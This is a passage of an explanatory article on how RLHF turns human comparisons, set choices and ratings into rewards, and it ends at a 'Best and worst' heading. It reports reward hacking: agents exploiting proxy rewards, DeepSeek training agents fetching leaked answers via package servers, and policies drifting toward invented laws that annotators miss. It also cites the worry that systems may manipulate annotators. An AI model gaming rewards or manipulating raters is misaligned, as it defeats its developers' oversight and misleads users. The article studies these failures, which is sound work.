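# Eliciting human preferences for reinforcement learning: comparisons, choices among sets, ratings, and how each can be gamed

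## How does a person's judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that earned high rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's judgements of the system's outputs. RLHF is best known for training large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, but engineers have also used it for robots, games and image generation.

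An annotator (a person who judges outputs, usually for pay) may say which of two answers is better, pick the best of several, or score one answer on its own. Each recorded judgement is a preference signal, and the form of the question is the signal's format. The format matters because the system learns about the annotator's judgement only from the record, and a comparison, a choice and a score record different things.

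### Why not write the reward down?

In a few tasks, such as chess, a programmer can state the reward exactly, because the program wins, draws or loses. Most of what people want from a machine has no such score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, where it is hard to say what the reward should be. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives a more modest example, tuning a car's suspension. No formula captures a comfortable ride, but a passenger can easily tell which of two settings feels better.

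Designers can write an approximate reward, but according to Kaufmann and colleagues, such a reward is often given for behaviour that only tends to accompany the goal. A system that searches hard enough will then find ways to get the reward without reaching the goal. Their examples include agents that accumulate intermediate rewards and never finish the task, and agents that leave a game early to avoid losing points. This is called reward hacking.

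Another way around the problem is to show the system how to do the task and let it infer the aim. This requires someone who can do the task well, and a system that learns this way struggles to outperform its teacher. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. Judging takes less skill than demonstrating, since someone who cannot write a good sonnet may still know which of two sonnets is better.

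Two research groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, and the label RLHF came later. Much of the current method dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour.

### One request in three formats

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a message to the landlord about broken heating. The chatbot is a policy, which in this field means a rule that turns situations or prompts into actions or answers. Its developers have usually begun with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Because the model picks its words partly at random, one prompt can produce several different messages:

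- Answer A is four polite sentences that give the date the heating failed and ask when a repair will happen.
- Answer B is one curt sentence demanding a repair.
- Answer C is a long, assured letter that cites a housing law which does not exist.

An annotator who does not look up the law might leave these records.

| Format | What the annotator does | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reads A and B, prefers A | A beats B |
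| Choice from a set | Reads A, B and C, picks A | A beats B and C; nothing about B against C |
| Rating | Scores each answer alone, out of 7 | A gets 6, B gets 3, C gets 5 |

The comparison doesn't show whether A is good or just less bad than B. The ratings seem to, provided a 6 means the same thing across answers and annotators. None of the records contains a reason, so the system can't determine from them whether A won for its politeness, its length or the date.

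Real interfaces often mix or extend the formats. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes several. In the 2017 work, annotators pressed left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which ChatGPT built, annotators rated answers on one screen and ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst on another. Each ranking therefore gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Because the comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily, the InstructGPT team trained on all the pairs from a prompt as a single unit to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common.

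### From choices to a reward

A model produces too many answers during training for any developer to pay people to read them all. Developers instead use the judgements they have to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a number, how good people would find the answer. Ratings make this fairly direct, because the reward model can learn to predict the score itself. Comparisons only show which answer a person preferred, so the developer also needs an assumption about how the reward model's numbers relate to people's choices.

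The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards and exp is the exponential function. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Luce choice rule extends the same idea to choices among more than two options.

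The formula gives the probability of each choice from the rewards, but the developer has only the choices and needs to infer the rewards. Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the rewards that would have made the recorded choices most probable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this intuitively as adjusting the reward model's predicted win rates until they match the win rates in the human data. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting reward for A is about 1 higher than for B. If 90 choose A, the difference is about 2.2.

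In practice many pairs get only one judgement each. This is enough because the reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from messages to landlords carries over to messages to employers. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes the probability that the reward model assigned to that choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

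The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If every answer to the landlord request gained 100 points, so that A had 102 and B had 101, the predicted chance of preferring A would still be 73%, so comparisons fit both sets of rewards equally well. A message to a landlord with a reward of 2 could therefore be better written than a poem with a reward of 3, and a reward of zero does not mark the border between acceptable and bad.

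### From a reward to a new policy

Once the reward model exists, training continues for a while without new human judgements. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that keeping the reward model separate lets developers train it with ordinary supervised methods and test it in isolation. It also lets the policy keep learning from answers that no person has judged.

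Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty in place, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Suppose A and B are the only two answers and were equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the new policy produces A 73% of the time, the same rate at which annotators prefer it. With β at 10, it produces A more than 20,000 times for every B, so a moderate majority among annotators becomes a near-certainty in the system's behaviour.

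*Direct preference optimisation*, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives, solves the same equation for the reward. The reward then depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered an answer's probability and on a constant for the prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption about how rewards produce choices.

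*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems rarely go through these stages only once, and that they keep updating the preference data, test prompts and reward models, even though textbooks present the process as a sequence that ends with a finished policy. One reason for the updates is that a changed policy writes different answers, and the old comparisons may provide little information about them.

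### Bias, gameability and fidelity

Bias, gameability and fidelity are useful criteria for comparing the formats. Bias is a systematic pull on people's answers that is unrelated to the quality of what they judge. An annotator might favour the answer on the left of the screen, or assume that a long letter is a careful one. Gameability is how easily a system can raise a signal without improving what the signal should measure. Fidelity is how closely the learned reward matches what users would want if they were well informed. An informed tenant would not send Answer C, so a reward that ranks C highest has low fidelity, however many annotators liked it.

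Not every annotator bias can be gamed. The policy has no control over where an answer appears on the screen, so shuffling the order removes most of the harm from a tendency to favour the answer on the left. But the policy decides how much it writes, so if annotators favour long answers, training will push it to write longer ones.

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, counting how often it picks the answer the annotator preferred. A high score is evidence that the model judges similar pairs well, but that accuracy may not carry over to answers written by an optimised policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the evaluator used as the reference standard matched 79% of the held-out labels in LitBench, a creative-writing dataset whose labels come from votes. The paper notes that this figure covers the dataset's own stories and does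 not establish agreement with people on what a policy writes after optimisation.

The landlord's letter shows how a reward model can do well on test pairs and still train a bad policy. Suppose letters with invented laws appear in one test pair out of 200, and the reward model gets every one of those pairs wrong. Its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. But training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. If invented laws score highest, the policy will write more and more of them until most of its letters contain them.

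The error need not be large. Suppose the reward model scores C at 2.2 and A at 2. These scores predict that annotators will choose C over A 55% of the time, which is close to chance. If β is 10 and both answers are equally likely at the start, the policy will end up writing C about seven times as often as A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out more generally that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor when the reward model is learned. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimisation and have measured it in controlled experiments.

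A more accurate reward model would solve only part of this problem. If the annotators prefer C because none of them checks the law, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will still steer the policy towards the wrong answer. Kaufmann and colleagues report the worry that systems may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. Fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers help correct the reward model's mistakes, but they help with the annotators' mistakes only if somebody looks up the law.

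### Human preference data in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward used in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares the main ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, which gives an automatically verifiable reward. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge (a language model that gives comparisons or ratings in place of a person) then assesses each criterion and combines the results into a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. A rubric for the landlord's letter might make the request for a repair essential and list invented laws as a pitfall. If the judge knows the law, this would catch the flaw that a hurried annotator missed.

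According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it has replaced the conventional reward model with a judge that follows rubrics, and the same network both writes the answers and judges them. People still supply "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The later report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its model's gains from post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training) to better and more varied synthetic tasks and environments, though the model's initial training also changed. Staff complaints about failures help shape new tasks, so human judgement there influences what the model practises more than how its answers are scored. Despite automatic checking, DeepSeek reports frequent attempts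 at reward hacking during training, including by agents that obtained leaked answers through the servers that supply software packages.

Human preferences can also shape training indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. It uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known public collection of human comparisons, and does not train on the recorded preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Adding format checks and an AI judge's quality scores helped a little, but the human preferences remained the main signal. The best version matched people's choices on only about 66% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so an explicit rubric can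 still miss much of what the annotators noticed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still describes a direct role for people in training. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that post-training aimed at behaviour in line with the company's written constitution for Claude, and that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data used in reinforcement learning as part of the same model's training corpus. Chats may also be used for training when users send feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. The summary gives only a single size range for all text, more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), so it does not show how much of the corpus is preference data.

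## Why did pairwise comparison become the standard, and what does it measure?

Pairwise comparisons became standard because researchers found them easier for people to give than scores, and because early experiments with them worked. It is less clear what they measure. People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single reward function can represent those choices. An annotator who prefers one stretch of behaviour to another may also be judging either the outcome or how well the system acted.

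### The trouble with absolute scores

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on clips of behaviour, argued early for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from his AI control blog that appears on Arbital. He imagines having to score a single action between 0 and 1. The right score depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done. A plain four-sentence message to the landlord might deserve a high score if a weak model wrote it, but a middling one if the model could have written something much better. The annotator can't see the model's abilities or the messages it didn't write, but can judge two messages against each other when both are on the screen.

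Christiano considers three alternatives to comparison. One is to spread scores over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different numbers. The scores would have to be sensitive, because training doesn't reward an improvement that leaves the score unchanged, and consistent, because training compares scores given on different occasions. Christiano thinks these requirements conflict, and that random variation in the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose one message is 0.1 points better than another on a seven-point scale, but the annotator's scores vary from day to day along a bell curve with a standard deviation of about half a point. If the annotator scores the messages on different days, the better one will get the higher score only about 56% of the time. If the annotator reads both messages together, a severe mood affects them equally and cancels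 out.

Another option is to work out the proper score by studying the system. An evaluator with unlimited time could list every action the system can take, inspect the system closely enough to learn its abilities, and use both to score each action. Christiano has no objection to this in principle, but real annotators don't have the time.

The last alternative adds a critic that may propose a better action for each one the model takes. The annotator then adjusts the original action's rating according to how good the counterproposal is. This is already close to a comparison, and Christiano regards direct comparison as a simpler and cleaner version of it. In a direct comparison, one model can write both actions, so neither side has to move second and no separate critic has to be trained.

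Christiano expected comparisons to help most early in training, when every output is bad and an annotator would give nearly all of them the same low score. He based this on how rating felt when he imagined doing it, and his post reports no data.

### The 2017 experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. The researchers left out any pair a contractor couldn't compare. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour, so that contractors were more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total.

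The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because annotators make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Without this assumption, the formula would assign almost no probability to a mistake on an obvious pair, and fitting the model to that mistake might distort the rewards.

All the main tasks had a true score, which the researchers hid from the system and used to check its progress. With 700 comparisons per task, the system came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score on eight robotics tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system improved substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the system learned better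 from human feedback than a similar algorithm did from the game's own score. A system that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

Christiano and colleagues also used the method to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. The training used 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

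When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies were very long.

One experiment tested comparisons against scores, using software in place of a human annotator. The software reported either which clip had the higher true total reward or the totals themselves, which the reward model learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to predict. The Atari games didn't have this difficulty because the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. On those games, the two methods gave different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

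Because the software's scores contained no human error, this experiment shows only that comparisons can be easier for a model to learn from, not that people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano and colleagues give that consistency as their main reason for choosing comparisons, but they report it as an observation, without figures. It has since become a common assumption. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) both start from the premise that comparisons are easier to obtain than scores.

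### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a chatbot writes three drafts of the landlord's message, one friendly, one firm and one detailed. The annotators fall into three equal groups:

- The first group ranks them friendly, firm, detailed.
- The second group ranks them firm, detailed, friendly.
- The third group ranks them detailed, friendly, firm.

Two-thirds of the annotators prefer the friendly draft to the firm one, two-thirds prefer the firm draft to the detailed one, and two-thirds prefer the detailed draft to the friendly one. Each annotator's preferences are transitive, which means that an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The group's majority preferences still form a cycle, so they are not transitive.

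No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. The friendly draft would need a higher reward than the firm one, the firm one higher than the detailed one, and the detailed one higher than the friendly one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.69. The three gaps must add up to zero because they start and end at the same draft, but two-to-one majorities would make them add up to about 2.08. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three drafts the same reward, so it predicts a 50% split on every pair even though each has a two-to-one majority.

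Researchers have long known that human preferences need not be transitive, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites work from 1954 on this point. Psychologists have long asked how often one person's preferences form a circle, but the example above requires only that people disagree.

Christiano's post handles circular preferences by treating the comparison as a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a draft, and the one whose draft more people prefer wins what the other loses. The payoff for playing a against a′ is C(a, a′), the share of people who prefer a to a′ minus the share who prefer a′ to a. The friendly draft earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 against the firm one and −1/3 against the detailed one.

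A player who always chooses the same draft can expect to lose, because the opponent can choose the draft that beats it. A player who picks each of the three drafts with equal probability breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, against the friendly draft, this player earns 0 with the friendly draft, −1/3 with the firm one and 1/3 with the detailed one, for an average of zero. No strategy can guarantee more, since the opponent could copy it. This is the minimax solution, the strategy whose worst average result is as good as possible. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

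In the ordinary case, where one draft beats all the others, the minimax strategy always chooses that draft. When C(a, a′) is the difference between two values, the strategy picks the option with the highest value, just as a system with a reward would.

Christiano calls this "really the only possibly-sensible solution" for comparisons that may be intransitive, though he adds that it might still not be sensible. He is comfortable with it for most uses, even if the comparisons leave out how strongly people feel, because no alternative reliably does better than an option the solution uses. For example, people prefer the detailed draft to the friendly one, but the friendly draft does better against the firm draft than the detailed one does.

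### From the game to a training method

Kaufmann and colleagues trace research on this form of learning to work by Wang and colleagues in 2023, though the same game appears in Christiano's post. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned it into a method for language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer one to the other. Because the model never has to give each answer a score of its own, it can represent a circle. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

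best policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

When both sides play such a policy, neither can gain by changing. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a population whose preferences form the same two-to-one circle as the landlord drafts. Each of three kinds of people has a firm view about one pair of options and is indifferent about the others. If the three kinds make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy produces the three options 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives one option a slightly higher reward than the rest, so a system that maximises this reward produces that option every time. If the first kind of person becomes slightly more common than the others, the system switches to another option, while the Nash policy changes only a little. The usual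 penalty for drifting from the starting model would make this switch less abrupt.

They also point out that maximizing average reward can conflict with winning comparisons, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose one policy always writes answers worth 1. Another writes answers worth 10 a quarter of the time and answers worth 0 otherwise. The second policy's average reward is higher, at 2.5, but people would prefer the first policy's answer in about 55% of comparisons. The conflict arises only when a system can't produce its best answer every time.

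In training, the policy and an opponent each generate an answer. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the policy's answer wins. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The researchers tried this on text summaries and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the results, so the evaluation did not directly test whether people preferred them.

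Much of the later work is about how to reach the equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that developers penalise both players for drifting from the starting model because the penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible source of instability in simple self-play, where a policy competes against itself, and adds a step to stabilise it before applying the method to language models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

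Koriyama and Liang object that the Nash approach is pessimistic, because it prepares a policy for an adversary that always finds the most damaging alternative. They question whether that is the right goal for a system that only has to write good answers. Their method starts with an answer from the original model and repeatedly replaces it, favouring replacements that people prefer to the current answer. The new policy gives each answer a probability equal to the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

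Their mathematical results suggest that the choice between these methods often matters little. When preferences contain no circles or other patterns that scoring each answer separately can't express, both methods give the same policy as an ordinary reward. When such patterns are weak, the two methods nearly agree. In its first round, either method in effect rewards each answer for how well it compares, on average, with the original model's answers. Most of the correction for circles comes in the second round. The case for giving up a single reward therefore depends on how strong the circles are in the preferences developers collect.

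### Rewards collected or decisions made

The 2017 method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward the system collected in that clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people may be judging something else. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping the same wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

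Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total possible from the end)

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step and begins five steps from its goal, so its best possible score is −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it scores −2 and can still finish with another −3, so its regret is zero. If it takes two steps away, it also scores −2, but the best it can do from there is another −7, so its regret is 4. Partial return treats the two clips as equal. The regret model, using the same logistic formula, predicts that people will choose the clip with the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

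When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues adjust the regret formula to remove the effect of luck. If a lottery ticket happened to win, someone judging by partial return would approve of buying it, while someone judging by regret would still count it as a bad decision.

The assumption also affects what a system can learn, even from unlimited data. For example, a system might have to choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is slightly better on average, but it would be slightly worse if the prize were 9. In both cases, people who compare outcomes by partial return and never make mistakes will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, so the system can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret instead, enough comparisons will always show which policies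 are best.

Another failure occurs because comparisons can't detect a constant added to every reward. The constant is harmless for answers to a single prompt, but not in a task that ends when the robot reaches its goal. A learned reward of +1 per step fits comparisons between clips of equal length as well as −1 does, but it makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared short routes, and 50 of them supplied 1,812 usable preferences. The researchers scored each model by its average penalty, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to giving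 people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret described the choices better than partial return, but much of what people chose remained hard to predict.

The regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when the set of comparisons was small, but with large sets both models produced near-optimal driving. These results come from one small game whose payoffs the participants had been taught. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in an unfamiliar task.

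The distinction matters less for chatbots than it would for systems that people judge on long sequences of actions, because developers usually treat a chatbot's whole answer as a single step.

### Training people to fit the model

If people don't judge as the algorithm assumes, a developer can change the algorithm or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game. They wanted to change how people turned their values into choices, without changing the values themselves.

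In one experiment, participants saw each route's partial return or its regret beside the clip. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices moved closer to the preference model based on it, and the rewards learned from those choices improved. Developers can't do this in practice, because calculating the number requires the reward they are trying to learn.

Another experiment taught people to calculate either regret or partial return. Both kinds of training made their answers fit the intended model more closely. The rewards learned from those answers were better after training in regret but comparatively poor after training in partial return. Answers can therefore fit an algorithm's assumptions better and still be less useful for learning what people want.

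The training carried over only partly to a new game with a spaceship and different payoffs. People trained in partial return kept using it, while those trained in regret showed no significant shift towards the regret model. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question was the easiest change, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that collecting preferences is partly survey design, because the answers depend on the interface as well as on what people want.

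### What training learns when Bradley-Terry is false

A developer can fit the Bradley-Terry model to any set of comparisons, whether or not people choose as it assumes. Pukdee and colleagues work out what the fitted rewards then mean. Training still brings the predicted win rates as close as it can to the real ones, but it gives more weight to pairs of answers that appear more often in the data:

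total error = sum over pairs of (share of comparisons × distance between real and predicted win rates)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The weights can decide which draft ranks first. Suppose annotators compare the friendly draft with the firm one, and the firm draft with the detailed one, but never the detailed draft with the friendly one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons perfectly and ranks the friendly draft first. It also predicts that 80% of people will prefer the friendly draft to the detailed one, but only 33% do. If the developer had instead left out the comparison between the friendly and firm drafts, the model would have ranked the firm draft first, and the developer would have trained a different chatbot from the same people's opinions.

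Pukdee and colleagues also say that the Bradley-Terry model is appropriate if the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, as if from two separate pools. An answer's reward is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among preferred answers divided by its frequency among rejected ones. An answer three times as common among the preferred answers would have a reward of about 1.1. Independence may fail when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

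More data does not remove the error caused by a wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation in which they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when the data broke the model's assumptions. In both cases the learned rewards converged steadily towards the closest fit the model allowed, so a developer who checked only for convergence would not have noticed the problem.

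## What does choosing from a larger set add?

An annotator who sees more than two answers at once can give more verdicts for the same amount of reading. Ranking four messages to a landlord takes four readings and settles all six pairs, while comparing each pair separately would take twelve readings. For nine messages, separate comparisons would take 72 readings instead of nine. The drawbacks are that the verdicts overlap, the annotator has to remember more, and the developer needs a formula for choices among several options. The usual formula goes wrong when some options are nearly identical.

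### Four questions about four messages

Suppose the chatbot adds a fourth message, D, which is friendly but doesn't ask for a repair. The developer can now ask an annotator several questions.

| Question | Possible replies | Pairs settled, out of 6 | Most information in a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of A and B is better? | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 3 | 2 bits |
| Which is best and which is worst? | 12 | 5 | about 3.6 bits |
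| What is the order from best to worst? | 24 | 6 | about 4.6 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figures in the table are upper limits. If nearly every annotator would pick A, the developer learns very little from seeing one of them do so.

Picks and rankings from larger sets are less informative than the number of pairs suggests. Picking A from four responses implies that A beats B, C and D, but the annotator made one choice among four options rather than three separate comparisons. A ranking of the four has the same limitation. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those match a ranking, and the other 40 contain circular preferences. A ranking therefore can't record one annotator's circular preferences, although circular preferences can still appear when the developer pools rankings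 from annotators who disagree.

Pair counts are most misleading when an annotator picks a prototype, one example shown to represent a group. Suppose software sorts 100 messages into four groups of 25 and shows one message from each. If the developer treats every message in the chosen group as better than every message outside it, one pick produces 1,875 pairwise verdicts, even though the annotator supplied at most 2 bits of information. The annotator may also pick a prototype for a feature that others in its group lack. If the prototype cites a real housing law and others in its group cite invented ones, those messages get the same credit.

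### The Luce choice rule

For picks from a larger set, the usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices is the Luce choice rule:

P(A chosen from the set) = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r) over every option in the set)

With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose three messages have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives choice probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

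The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The annotator picks the best message, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and so on. With the three messages, the annotator has a 67% chance of picking the best one first and a 73% chance of then preferring the middle one to the worst. The chance of ranking all three in order of their rewards is therefore 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. The chance of the reverse order is about 2.4%.

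In this example, people are 2.72 times as likely to pick the best message as the middle one. If the developer removes the worst message, the chances become 73% and 27%, but the ratio is still 2.72. The ratio depends only on the two rewards being compared, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Assuming this property lets researchers apply results from simple cases to larger ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses only decisions between two options because, under this assumption, a choice among many reduces to choices between pairs.

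### What a duplicate does

Suppose annotators think A and B are equally good, so half choose each. The developer then adds a copy of A with "Hello" changed to "Dear". The copy gives nobody a new reason to prefer A to B, so half will probably still choose B and the other half will split between the two versions of A. The Luce rule instead predicts that a third will choose each message, which cuts B's share from 50% to 33%. Economists often illustrate this problem with a commuter who can travel by car or red bus and is then offered an otherwise identical blue bus.

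In training, the developer works backwards from choices to rewards. If 25% of annotators choose each copy of A and 50% choose B, the Luce rule fits these choices exactly by giving B a reward about 0.69 higher. If three copies of A split the same 50%, B's apparent advantage rises to 1.10. The reward model learns to favour B because B was unlike the other messages on the screen. This could easily happen in practice, because a chatbot may give much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

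The size and even the direction of the error depend on the format. Suppose the same annotators rank A, its copy and B, and always put the two copies next to each other. B comes first in half the rankings and last in the other half. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, B wins half its comparisons with each copy, and all three messages correctly get the same reward. If the developer instead fits the Plackett-Luce model to the whole rankings, B's reward is about 0.25 lower than the others'.

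Like duplicates, decoys can affect which message people choose. A decoy is similar to another message but clearly worse, and including it can make the better message more attractive.

### Fitting a ranking or splitting it into pairs

InstructGPT's developers split their annotators' rankings into pairs before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared this with fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking of K options. They assumed that people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of each answer.

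Under these assumptions, both methods get closer to the true reward as the data grow. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives estimates that vary less than those from splitting, for the same number of rankings. Splitting loses some information because it treats overlapping verdicts as separate pieces of evidence. Zhu and colleagues simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of either four or nine answers, with three random features per answer. Both methods became more accurate with more rankings, but fitting the whole ranking gave the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine answers.

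The guarantee they prove for limited data is worse for fitting whole rankings than for splitting them, and it weakens as the set grows. They think this is because their proof is loose, and their simulation supports this. The assumption about how people rank is a more serious limit. In the example with the duplicated message, the Plackett-Luce model was false, and splitting the rankings gave the right rewards while fitting them whole, supposedly the more efficient method, did not. InstructGPT's procedure may have lost some precision, but fitting whole rankings would not necessarily have produced a better chatbot.

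Neither method guarantees a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less than the best policy on average, however many judgements the developer collects. This happens because the data barely cover some answers, whose rewards may look high by chance. Their pessimistic remedy is to find a range of rewards that fit the data and judge each policy by the low end of that range. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near answers like those that annotators have judged.

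Zhu and colleagues consider only small sets because people can hold and process only a few items at once. They cite a 2003 recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options. InstructGPT's largest rankings exceeded that limit, with nine answers. An annotator who loses track of the middle answers will place them partly by guesswork, so the ranking provides less reliable information than its number of pairs suggests.

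### Best and worst

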